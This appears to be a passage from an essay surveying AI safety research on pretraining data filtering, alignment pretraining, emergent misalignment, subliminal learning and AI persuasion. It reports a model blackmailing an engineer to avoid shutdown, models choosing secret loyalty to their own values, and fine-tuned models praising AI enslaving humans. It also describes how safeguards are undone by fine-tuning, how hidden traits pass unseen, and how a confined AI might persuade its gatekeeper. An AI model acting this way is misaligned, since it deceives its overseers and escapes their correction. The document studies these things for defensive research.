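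Developers can filter training text to withhold knowledge that somebody might misuse, such as how to make a virus more dangerous, or to keep a model from acquiring bad habits, such as insulting people. Filtering has worked well for withholding knowledge, but the results for preventing bad habits are mixed, and it has sometimes backfired.

### Withholding hazardous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce models that knew little about biological weapons but were otherwise normal. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, one on unfiltered text and the others on text from which a filter had removed hazardous biology.

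The filter had two stages. The first searched every document for technical terms from a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. About 92 percent of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed. In the second stage, a small model trained to recognise hazardous text classified the rest, using about 0.83 percent as much computing as the training. The strictest version of the filter skipped the second stage and discarded every document with two or more listed terms. This removed 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents, including a good deal of harmless biology.

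The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent on the original test, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The researchers therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which a model could not compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, but did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

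O'Brien and colleagues next tested whether further training would restore the missing knowledge. Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further, and several hundred steps are usually enough to undo safeguards that developers add after pretraining. They trained their filtered models on the withheld material for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, and the models resisted relearning it far better than models with the usual safeguards. Further training on harmless Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, an alternative method that scrambles a finished model's processing of hazardous text.

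The attack used 300 million tokens, only about one for every 1,800 in the original training, and took 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands more. They expect good material to be harder to get than computing time, since the collection and test they used cost more than $200,000 to make.

Filtering gave no protection against the simpler approach of giving a model the relevant information. The researchers had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then let the filtered models read the relevant abstract before answering. The models did well because they could still understand and use the text. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, but no combination withstood both further training and access to the relevant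 text.

A learner on a supervised text channel would have the same weakness, since its ignorance of a subject would protect people only until somebody typed the material in. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the material can also read it without the model's help. They also suggest that a company could make use of the weakness by keeping hazardous knowledge in a separate database and giving the model access to it only in conversations with trusted users. That would require a reliable way to recognise those users, much like Samu's inputs for its caregivers.

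They also tried teaching the models false biology. This did not improve on filtering, and it often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions, perhaps because even false biology made them more familiar with the subject.

### Removing words and leaving the document

A filter that discards whole documents also discards the harmless text in them. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. A small classifier flagged the medical tokens in each document. In one version, the model could read the flagged tokens but was not trained to predict them. In the other, a blank placeholder replaced them. For example, a news report about disease in Syria would keep its sentences about the war but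 lose the names of symptoms.

With about 1/7,000 of the training compute, an ordinary model would predict medical text as well as the largest model trained with blanked-out tokens. For a model trained with whole documents removed, the fraction was about 1/30. Both filtering methods became more effective as the models grew. The filtered models scored near chance on questions from Indian and American medical exams. They scored slightly lower in biology and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

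These models were not cautious about subjects they had not been taught. One described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria", and another reply listed dry lips as a possible symptom of cancer and heart disease. Anyone who withholds a subject from a model therefore also has to teach it to decline questions about that subject.

The newest test of whether filtering lasts uses protein language models, which learn to predict sequences of letters that stand for the building blocks of proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) compares models of 3 billion parameters by how well their rankings of proteins agree with laboratory measurements, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. On viral proteins, the filtered model started 0.116 below the unfiltered one. After 3,000 steps of further training on a mixture that included viral proteins,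 it was still 0.063 behind. A copy that first trained on all the withheld data caught up completely. Filtering thus made learning the missing subject take longer and require more training, but did not prevent it.

Commercial filters are often cruder than these. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing duplicates, pornography and personal data from a new model's pretraining text, while filters for individual harms are still planned.

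### Stories about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether the text about AI in a model's training data affects how the model behaves. Much of what people write about AI, from *2001: A Space Odyssey* to safety research, describes machines that deceive or rebel. A model trained to predict such text might learn that AI systems behave this way, and do the same when told it is an AI.

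They trained four models, again with 6.9 billion parameters and on about 550 billion tokens. The first received ordinary text. For the second, they removed most discussion of AI by searching for a long list of terms, such as "HAL 9000". The third and fourth received ordinary text plus artificial documents, such as news reports, lectures and stories, which made up about 1 percent of the total. The third model's documents showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, while the fourth model's showed them behaving well and explained why.

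The test consisted of 4,174 situations, each with two possible actions. In one situation, an AI system is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to its own values. The second choice counts as misaligned, meaning it goes against what the people responsible for the system want. The artificial documents covered 2,671 of the situations. The researchers held back the rest, which came from a textbook, to see whether the models would apply what they had learned to situations the documents didn't cover. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any training as an assistant.

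| Training text | Situations covered by the documents | Situations held back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would produce the misaligned action half the time. The ordinary model chose it slightly less often than that, so it had hardly any preference, and adding bad examples only raised its rate to chance. On the held-out situations, the bad examples made no difference. The case that training on stories about badly behaved machines makes a model behave badly therefore depends mainly on the filtered model, which did better than the ordinary one on both sets.

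The good examples had a much larger effect, even in situations that no document had covered. Adding filtering to them gave about the same result as the good examples alone. Caregivers who followed this evidence would spend more effort on teaching than on filtering.

All four models then received the same assistant training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on examples of well-behaved AI. The examples reduced average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. They worked nearly as well when the researchers added them only in the last tenth or even the last hundredth of pretraining, so they do not seem necessary from the beginning.

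Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their test is simple. Choosing the better of two written actions is much easier than behaving well over a long task, and GPT-5.2, a much larger model, chose the misaligned action less than 1 percent of the time. The researchers also trained each version only once, so the smaller differences could be partly luck.

Evidence from a commercial model supports the same conclusion. In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models, including its own Claude 4, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) now attribute this mainly to gaps in Claude's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. They think that in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what its pretraining text had led it to expect of an AI system. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved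 worse when the AI system in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

They then trained a model on artificial documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how it wants its models to behave, and on stories about AI systems behaving admirably. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. In a separate experiment, training on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant simply resisted temptation reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the assistant in the examples also gave ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

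Early training text can also change what a model learns from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two models on different accounts of the values behind good conduct, then gave both the same training in that conduct. The two models adopted different values.

### Why some toxic text can help

The case for sheltering a learner is weakest when the aim is to prevent toxic language. In 2023, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* reported that the models trained on the most heavily filtered text produced the least toxic output but were also the worst at recognising toxic text. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when developers correct the model after this training, as they nearly always do.

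They trained models of one billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of cleaned web text, plus posts from 4chan, the message board whose users had attacked Tay. The posts made up between zero and 25 percent of the total. They kept the amount of clean text constant, so any difference had to come from the 4chan posts. An automatic rater then scored the toxicity of the models' replies to 3,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100.

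Before any correction, the models trained with 4chan posts were more toxic, as expected. The researchers then tried several corrections. The simplest was a written instruction to be respectful. Another was steering, in which a program shifts the model's internal activity away from the pattern associated with toxicity while the model produces text. They also tried ordinary fine-tuning and preference training, in which the model learns to favour the better of two replies. The table gives the toxicity score and, in brackets, the model's average penalty for errors in predicting ordinary web text. A higher penalty means the correction has damaged the model's general ability.

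| Correction | Clean text only | With 10 percent 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 (2.60) | 49.5 (2.62) |
| Written instruction | 32.1 (2.62) | 29.1 (2.62) |
| Weak steering | 36.3 (2.63) | 16.3 (2.65) |
| Strong steering | 19.8 (2.88) | 2.6 (3.23) |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 (2.68) | 37.6 (2.71) |
| Preference training | 38.9 (2.71) | 27.5 (2.73) |

With every correction method, the model trained on 4chan data ended up less toxic than the clean model. The toxicity score of 2.6 is impressive, but reaching it greatly reduced general ability. A fairer comparison is between the 4chan model with weak steering and the clean model with strong steering. The 4chan model was less toxic and lost less ability. Steering helped most when 4chan made up about 10 percent of the training data, and helped less at higher shares. With ordinary fine-tuning, the benefit was very small.

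The proposed explanation is that a learner needs a clear representation of what it should avoid. A model represents a concept roughly as a direction in the space of its internal activity. When it has more concepts than dimensions, some directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues call this entanglement and define it for a concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept j:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j other than i

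Each v is a vector of length 1. A concept's entanglement is 0 if its vector is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. If N concepts share M dimensions, the largest entanglement among them is at least √[(N − M) / ((N − 1)M)], which is 0.43 for 12 concepts in 4 dimensions.

When two concepts are entangled, their directions overlap, so steering along one also moves the model along the other. If "toxic" has an overlap of 0.8 with a harmless concept such as "angry character in a novel", pushing the model 10 units away from toxicity also moves it 8 units away from angry characters. With an overlap of 0.5, the side effect is only 5 units, so developers can push harder before the model's writing suffers.

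In a tiny artificial model with 12 patterns and 4 dimensions, rare patterns were more entangled than common ones, and adding examples of the rare patterns reduced their entanglement. The evidence from the larger models is less direct. Simple detectors attached to various parts of the model recognised toxic text about one percentage point better, on average, after training with 25 percent 4chan posts. More of the detectors were also highly accurate, which helps because steering uses only the best ones. The explanation is plausible, but the detoxification results are stronger evidence than these internal measurements.

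The benefit also depends on somebody making the correction. If a caregiver let the learner read 4chan and never corrected it, the learner would only become ruder. When neither model was steered, attacks with specially constructed prompts succeeded 80 percent of the time against the clean model and 82 percent against the 4chan model. With strong steering, the rates were 46 and 38.5 percent, a difference small enough to be chance with 200 prompts.

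### Facts and manners

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these results can be consistent with the success with biology, though the two seem to conflict. A fact about a virus is precise, and a model can learn it only from the few documents that contain it. Insulting someone takes no special knowledge, only words that a model learns from ordinary English, so removing insults from its training text does not remove the ability.

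The same difference appeared when Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. The model trained with medical tokens blanked out refused medical questions about twice as often as the ordinary model, and was not noticeably more likely to refuse other questions. They think this is because it only had to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxic text, by contrast, mostly consists of familiar words in bad combinations, and a model needs examples to recognise it. Their models struggled with the finer distinction between texts on neurology and texts on infectious disease, which fits this explanation. But the model trained with whole documents removed was bad at limiting its refusals to medical questions, so the method of filtering matters as well as the subject.

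For Samu, this would mean that a family could reasonably withhold some dangerous facts altogether but should at some point show it an insult and explain what is wrong with the insult. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) has evidence on the timing. The interventions it compares include training a model on unsafe text labelled as unsafe. With ordinary ways of generating text, models trained only on safe text throughout were the least safe before any training as assistants. The safest were trained first on general safe text, with the interventions introduced 20 or 60 percent of the way through. This resembles Bátfai's order of shelter first and guided exposure afterwards. But with a different method of generating text, designed to steer the model towards safe replies, starting the interventions at the beginning worked best, so the right moment depends on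 how people will use the model.

### After the channel opens

Training on filtered text is useful only if its effects last once the model encounters other text. The effects often survive further training on harmless material. Tice and colleagues trained their finished models on another 728 million tokens of quiz questions and programming exercises, and the differences between the models remained. Results for image generators are less encouraging. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that even models trained without any unsafe pictures sometimes produced them, and that later fine-tuning on only safe pictures increased the rate, by about nine percentage points in two of the models.

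Harmful training examples can do far more damage, even when they are few and narrow. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks. In each, a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give bad answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or suggesting a hitman to someone fed up with her husband. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. On a selected set of eight questions, about 20 percent of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure after fine-tuning was about 50 percent.

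Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it. *Emergent Misalignment*, the first paper on the effect, also reports that a harmless reason for the insecure code, such as a class on computer security, prevented it. The effect therefore seems to occur because the models learn something about the assistant's intentions as well as about code. Bad material could change a learner's whole character if it comes without an explanation, but may do no harm if a caregiver explains it honestly.

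OpenAI's usual training in good conduct did not prevent GPT-4o from becoming misaligned. Betley and colleagues also tested two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, one with such training and one without. Both became misaligned, and the version without it gave more misaligned answers when the questions used the same programming format. Training in good conduct may therefore provide some resistance, though the researchers caution that this difference might not hold for other models.

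Better pretraining text has not clearly made models more resistant to harmful fine-tuning either. In the most direct test so far, Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four of their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Every model became misaligned on every dataset, and none did consistently better than the others. After fine-tuning on the financial advice, the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

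Two smaller results suggest that early training still has some influence. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used an artificial world where each task had a good and a bad version. Small models learned the good versions and were then retrained on the bad version of a single task. The share of bad material in pretraining had little effect on how much other tasks changed if the retrained task was easy, but if it was hard, the change in other tasks relative to the change in the retrained task rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 as that share increased. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning partly predicted how misaligned its answers would be afterwards.

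Stopping harmful fine-tuning early may protect a model more than having trained it on filtered text. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models usually master the narrow task before they become misaligned in general. In one example, a model trained on insecure code had learned the task by step 8 and still behaved well elsewhere, but at step 40 it was misaligned. Betley and colleagues had concluded from their own experiments that stopping early would not solve the problem, because the model kept getting better at the task after the misalignment appeared. Developers who can accept a slightly worse result on the task could still stop in time if they test the model's general behavior during training.

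Further training can seem to repair the damage when it has only partly done so. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o was trained on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless replies. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard test. But when its system message described a programming task, as the insecure examples had, it still gave misaligned answers to two of the eight questions. Caregivers who retrained a learner after a bad lesson and checked it only in friendly conversation would probably conclude that the retraining had worked. Restoring an earlier copy, as Turing's mechanic would have done, is more reliable, as long as somebody notices that the learner has gone wrong.

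## What caregivers who read everything can still miss

Bátfai chose a written channel partly because caregivers can monitor it well, and a family could read a day's typing in minutes. But commercial language models learn from far more text than people could read, and even someone who read it all would miss some of what a model learns from it.

### How long the reading would take

Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies of 18,573 people and estimated that adults read English non-fiction silently at 238 words a minute. At 240 words a minute, a caregiver who reads for 2,000 hours a year, roughly a full-time job, gets through

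240 × 60 × 2,000 = 28,800,000 words a year.

Some researchers train models on 100 million words, about as much language as a child encounters while growing up. One caregiver could read that in three and a half years, and ten sharing the work could read it in about four months.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes commercial models from the Chinese company Alibaba that learned from 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a similar amount, more than 32 trillion. At three quarters of a word per token, 36 trillion tokens is 27 trillion words, which would take one person about 940,000 years to read. The conversion is rough for computer code and for languages other than English. The real figure is probably higher, because 240 words a minute is an ordinary reading speed, and deciding whether a text would be a bad influence takes longer.

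Developers therefore have to use programs to check the text. Qwen's developers used one to label over 30 trillion tokens for subject, educational value and safety, among other things. At this scale, even a small error rate leaves a lot of text mislabeled. Suppose the 36 trillion tokens come in 36 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each, and one document in 10,000 is harmful. Suppose also that the program catches 99 percent of the harmful documents and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It would flag about 364 million documents, of which only one in a hundred would be harmful. Reading just the flagged ones would take a single caregiver about 9,500 years.

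The developers could discard everything the program flagged. They would lose about 1 percent of the harmless text, much less than O'Brien and colleagues' strictest biology filter removed. But 36,000 of the 3.6 million harmful documents would still get through, and a few hundred can be enough to implant an unwanted behaviour in a model. The missed documents would probably not be a random sample, since a program that is bad at recognising one kind of harm will keep missing that kind.

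### A preference learned from lists of numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model can acquire a preference from text that contains no sign of it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the experiment. A system message tells one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. The teacher is then asked to continue sequences such as 378, 232, 489, 550 with more random numbers. A program discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format. The researchers fine-tune a second copy of the model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The student never receives the message about cats. The researchers then ask it 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", a hundred times each.

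When the teacher loved wolves, the share of answers that mentioned a wolf rose from 8.9 percent to 50.4 percent in the best of the standard set-ups. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, 2026) trained students on 100,000 lists of two-digit numbers from a teacher that loved cats. When asked which animal they loved, the students named a cat in 42 percent of answers, compared with 8 percent for the original model. The method does not work for every animal, and Nief and colleagues could not get a preference for dolphins to transfer at all.

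What the student picks up is often cruder than what the teacher had. Amjith and colleagues also trained students on numbers from a teacher that hated cats, and these students named a cat as an animal they loved 39 percent of the time. They had apparently picked up the subject of cats but not the hatred. The teacher's attitude did make a big difference with the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite in 65 percent of answers when the teacher loved it and 3 percent when the teacher hated it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often pick up traits similar to the teacher's, sometimes more strongly than the teacher's own trait. Nief and colleagues saw something similar when students of wolf-loving teachers chose the wolverine. A caregiver who tested a student only for the trait that worried her could therefore miss a similar one.

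The numbers also changed how the students handled pictures, although nobody had trained them on any. Amjith and colleagues used a model that processes both text and images, and 53 of their 56 students came to represent unrelated pictures as slightly more like pictures of the teacher's favourite thing. When an image generator used a student whose teacher favoured cats to interpret the request "My favorite cute creature", the share of pictures showing a cat rose by 8.9 percentage points. Colours and art styles hardly changed.

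### Why numbers can carry a preference

Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student starting as the same model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises it: under suitable conditions, training a student on the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in a direction aligned with the teacher's.

A simplified version of the mathematics shows why. Let the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change Δ. On any given input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J records how much each output changes when each weight changes. A small training step of size η, which brings the student's output closer to the teacher's, changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between that change and Δ is

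Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η|JΔ|², which is never negative.

This holds whatever the input is about. Take a model with two weights that outputs a number. The output rises by 1 for each unit added to the first weight and by 2 for each unit added to the second. Training the teacher to favor cats has raised its first weight by 0.3 and its second by 0.1, so its output is 0.5 higher. With η = 0.1, learning from that output raises the student's weights by 0.05 and 0.10. If a higher first weight makes a model favor cats more, the student now favors them slightly more after training only on a number.

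However, the guarantee covers only the student's weights as a whole, which never move away from the teacher's. A particular preference may or may not transfer. For example, if fondness for cats depended on the first weight minus the second, the teacher's fondness would have risen by 0.2, but the student's would have fallen by 0.05.

The argument also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but in the experiments with cats and wolves only its system message had. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They measured how the message about the favourite animal changed the teacher's internal activity and averaged the changes into a single direction, of the kind developers use to steer a model. Training on the numbers shifted the student's activity in nearly the same direction. When they removed that direction from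 the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the students acquired almost none of the preference. Steering the original model directly did not make it prefer raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students whose teachers loved those animals did not acquire the preference either.

Some of the signal can be as simple as how often each number comes first. Tang and colleagues counted how often a biased teacher began its replies with each number, then generated new lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies, which destroyed any pattern in the order. In Pythia, a family of small open models, these lists still transferred 40 to 92 percent as much of the preference as the teacher's real lists did. In the larger OLMo models, they transferred only 5 to 36 percent as much. A program that tallied numbers might therefore detect that a Pythia teacher's lists were unusual, but the tally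 wouldn't reveal that the cause was a preference for dogs or bears.

### How much the shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different random weights. Tang and colleagues tested this condition on thousands of students and compared them with control students that had learned from an unbiased model's numbers. The table shows how many students became more likely than every control to name the teacher's animal. The last column shows the median rise in that probability among those students.

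| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, pretraining text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, text in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect can occur without a shared starting point, but it was usually small in those cases. Exceptions included a student that rose by 61 points although it shared neither starting weights nor text order with its teacher. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models mostly came after long training that also damaged the students' general language ability, and a developer would probably notice that damage.

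Nief and colleagues consider the whole effect a fragile by-product of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. The size of the addition depends on a setting called the rank. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 65,536. The wolf preference appeared in 20.8 percent of answers at rank 8, 50.4 percent at rank 32 and 10.3 percent at rank 512. With full fine-tuning, the effect disappeared. But Tang and colleagues got a preference to transfer in a small Pythia model with full fine-tuning, so calling the whole effect a by-product of LoRA is too strong.

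"Fragile" seems fair, though. The student that mentioned wolves in half its answers had the same standard system message in training and in the test. When the researchers left that message out of the test, the student mentioned wolves in 12.9 percent of its answers, not far above its starting rate. This makes the effect less dangerous but also easier to overlook, since to see it a caregiver has to test the learner under the conditions in which people will use it.

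### Caregivers that are themselves models

This matters most when AI models do the teaching, and to some extent they already do. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a pretraining collection of 20 trillion tokens, for which the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion, mostly by rephrasing existing web pages. Blank and colleagues found that a preference can pass through paraphrases and computer code as well as numbers. If the model that rewrites the web pages is closely related to the one that learns from them, its quirks could pass to the learner through pages that look ordinary. Developers can reduce the risk by using a teacher from an unrelated model family.

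That precaution works less well if the teacher also shares its probabilities. In one common form of training, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies the probability it would have given to every possible next token. Tang and colleagues passed on a preference for bears this way in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, even though they had screened the text for bears. They found no consistent advantage for students that shared a model with their teacher. Much of the preference passed through the probabilities for animal names, which never appeared in the text. A strict text-only channel would block this, because the teacher could send only the characters it chose, not the probabilities it gave to the alternatives.

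Human caregivers pose much less of a problem. A father who loves cats may have favourite numbers, but his brain and the learner share no weights, so there is no reason copying his numbers should make the learner fond of cats. He will pass on his love of cats by talking about them, and the rest of the family can read what he says. Samu would have been safe even with another Samu as its teacher, because it kept a separate network for every triplet, so a lesson about numbers could not have altered what it had learned about cats.

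For other learners, caregivers can inspect the learner as well as its lessons. Amjith and colleagues worked out which words became more likely because of the changes fine-tuning had made to a student's weights. This identified the hidden trait of nearly every student, without access to the numbers it had learned from. Turing's schoolmaster was to know nothing detailed about the machine's workings, so the mechanic would have had to do this instead.

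### What the learner's messages do to the caregiver

A caregiver who watches the channel also reads what the learner sends back, and so could be persuaded by it. The evidence that a confined AI could persuade someone to release it used to come mainly from role-play in which a man played the AI. Large experiments have since tested persuasion by real AI systems, but on political opinions and charity, not on gatekeepers.

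*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on opinions, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated the policy again. A comparison group had a neutral chat instead. The human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters among them also chose the policies and had about eight hours of paid time to research them.

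| Human persuaders | Change in agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

No individual persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average. The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but it did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount.

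In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence. In two experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le found that leading models were also more persuasive than ordinary campaign advertisements (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, 2026).

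The AI's lead seems to come from quantity. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to replies of human length at human speed, it did only as well as the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. A family could easily impose the same limits on a learner, which would also make its messages quicker to read, but the learner would still be about as persuasive as a champion debater.

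When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. But a caregiver talks to the learner every day, so each conversation could renew an effect that had faded since the last. The participants were also strangers to their persuaders, whereas HAL's trainer grew attached to HAL, and such attachment may make people easier to persuade.

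However, the researchers had told the AI to persuade, and the participants had no particular reason to resist. A family could also ask someone who took no part in the conversation to review the transcript, but the reviewer would have to look up the claims, not just read them. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants' suspicions that their partner had made things up were almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false. Checking 37 claims from a 14-minute conversation would take about three hours at five minutes each.

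## Learning from a child's amount of text, with and without pictures

Caregivers can check everything a learner reads only if the amount of text is small, perhaps the roughly 100 million words that a child encounters while growing up. But a child can also look at things, such as a cup, when people mention them. Researchers have tested how much seeing things matters by training small language models on a child's amount of text, with and without pictures.

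### The BabyLM challenge

BabyLM is a yearly contest, begun in 2023, to train the best language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller division. According to *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025), the text that the organisers offer for the larger division contains 29 million words of speech to children, 26 million of children's stories and 20 million of film subtitles, and the rest comes from simple encyclopedia articles and adult conversations. A model may go through its text only about ten times, because children don't hear everything hundreds of times and more repetitions would favour teams with more computers.

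Most of the tests give the model two sentences and count it right if it assigns the higher probability to the better one. BLiMP tests grammar this way, EWoK tests everyday knowledge of the world, and COMPS tests knowledge of the properties of things. In the entity-tracking test, a text describes objects going into and out of boxes, and the model must pick one box's contents from five options. A separate human-likeness score measures, among other things, whether words the model rates as unlikely also slow down human readers, and whether it learns words at about the same stage as children.

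In 2025, entrants could also use pictures or a teacher. In the image-and-text track, half of the organisers' 100 million words were captions for 2.9 million pictures. In the interaction track, the teacher was a larger language model. The table gives some scores for models trained on up to 100 million words. Human-likeness scores can be negative because they include correlations.

| What the model learned from | Language tests | Human-likeness | Average |
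|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, GPT-BERT design | 62.7 | 24.2 | 43.5 |
| Text only, GPT-2 design | 55.4 | 17.1 | 36.2 |
| Text and pictures, organisers' best model | 54.7 | 7.6 | 31.1 |
| Text and pictures, the only entry | 49.0 | −9.3 | 19.9 |
| Text and a teacher's corrections, organisers' model | 54.1 | 20.4 | 37.3 |
| Text and a teacher's scores, winning entry | 54.4 | 20.8 | 37.6 |

GPT-BERT, the design that won the 2024 contest, did better on text alone than any model that used pictures or a teacher. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) ended the separate tracks for pictures and teachers because there had been too few entries, no model that used a teacher had outperformed those in the text-only track, and no image entry had outperformed the organisers' own image models. Entrants may still use pictures or a teacher within the same word limits.

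Captions replaced half of the stories and conversations and tend to have simpler grammar, so this test could not separate the effect of adding pictures from the effect of changing the text. In the *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop*, Takmaz, Bylinina and Dotlačil report that their image-and-text models beat earlier models from the contest but did worse on language-only tests. They tried to recover the lost ability by averaging the models' weights with those of a text-only model. Charpentier and colleagues also mention a workshop paper by Ganescu and colleagues, whose models did outperform the organisers' image models. Ganescu and colleagues suggest that the track's results were poor because the ready-made image data supplied to entrants may have held their models back.

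A child's amount of plain text teaches grammar well. Some entries matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP. But they could not reliably learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt, which seems to become possible only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Reading that much would take one caregiver 65 to 130 years. People who raised a learner only on text they had read themselves would probably have to fine-tune it for each new task.

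### "Cup" in twenty sentences

An earlier experiment kept the text the same. In *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes*, Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2023) trained models on 4,300 to 2.1 million captioned pictures, with 64,000 to 32 million words of captions. Some models read only the captions. Others learned to match each picture with single words from its caption, so they could not learn about a word from the words around it. A third group received each picture with its whole caption.

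The researchers tested whether the models represented two words as similar when people consider them related, and whether the representations contained features that people list, such as that apples are edible. With little text, the models that matched pictures to single words did better on both tests than the caption-only models. At 32 million words, the caption-only models had caught up or moved ahead. The pictures helped little with learning which words are nouns or which are opposites.

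An example shows why the advantage shrinks with more text. Suppose a caregiver types twenty sentences about a cup, such as "drink from your cup" and "the cup is on the table". A learner that only reads can work out that "cup" is a noun and has to do with drinking and tables. If it has read similar sentences about glasses, it can hardly tell a cup from a glass. If one in 200 sentences about cups mentions a handle, the chance that at least one of the twenty does is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 10 percent. In 2,000 sentences, the learner would read about ten mentions.

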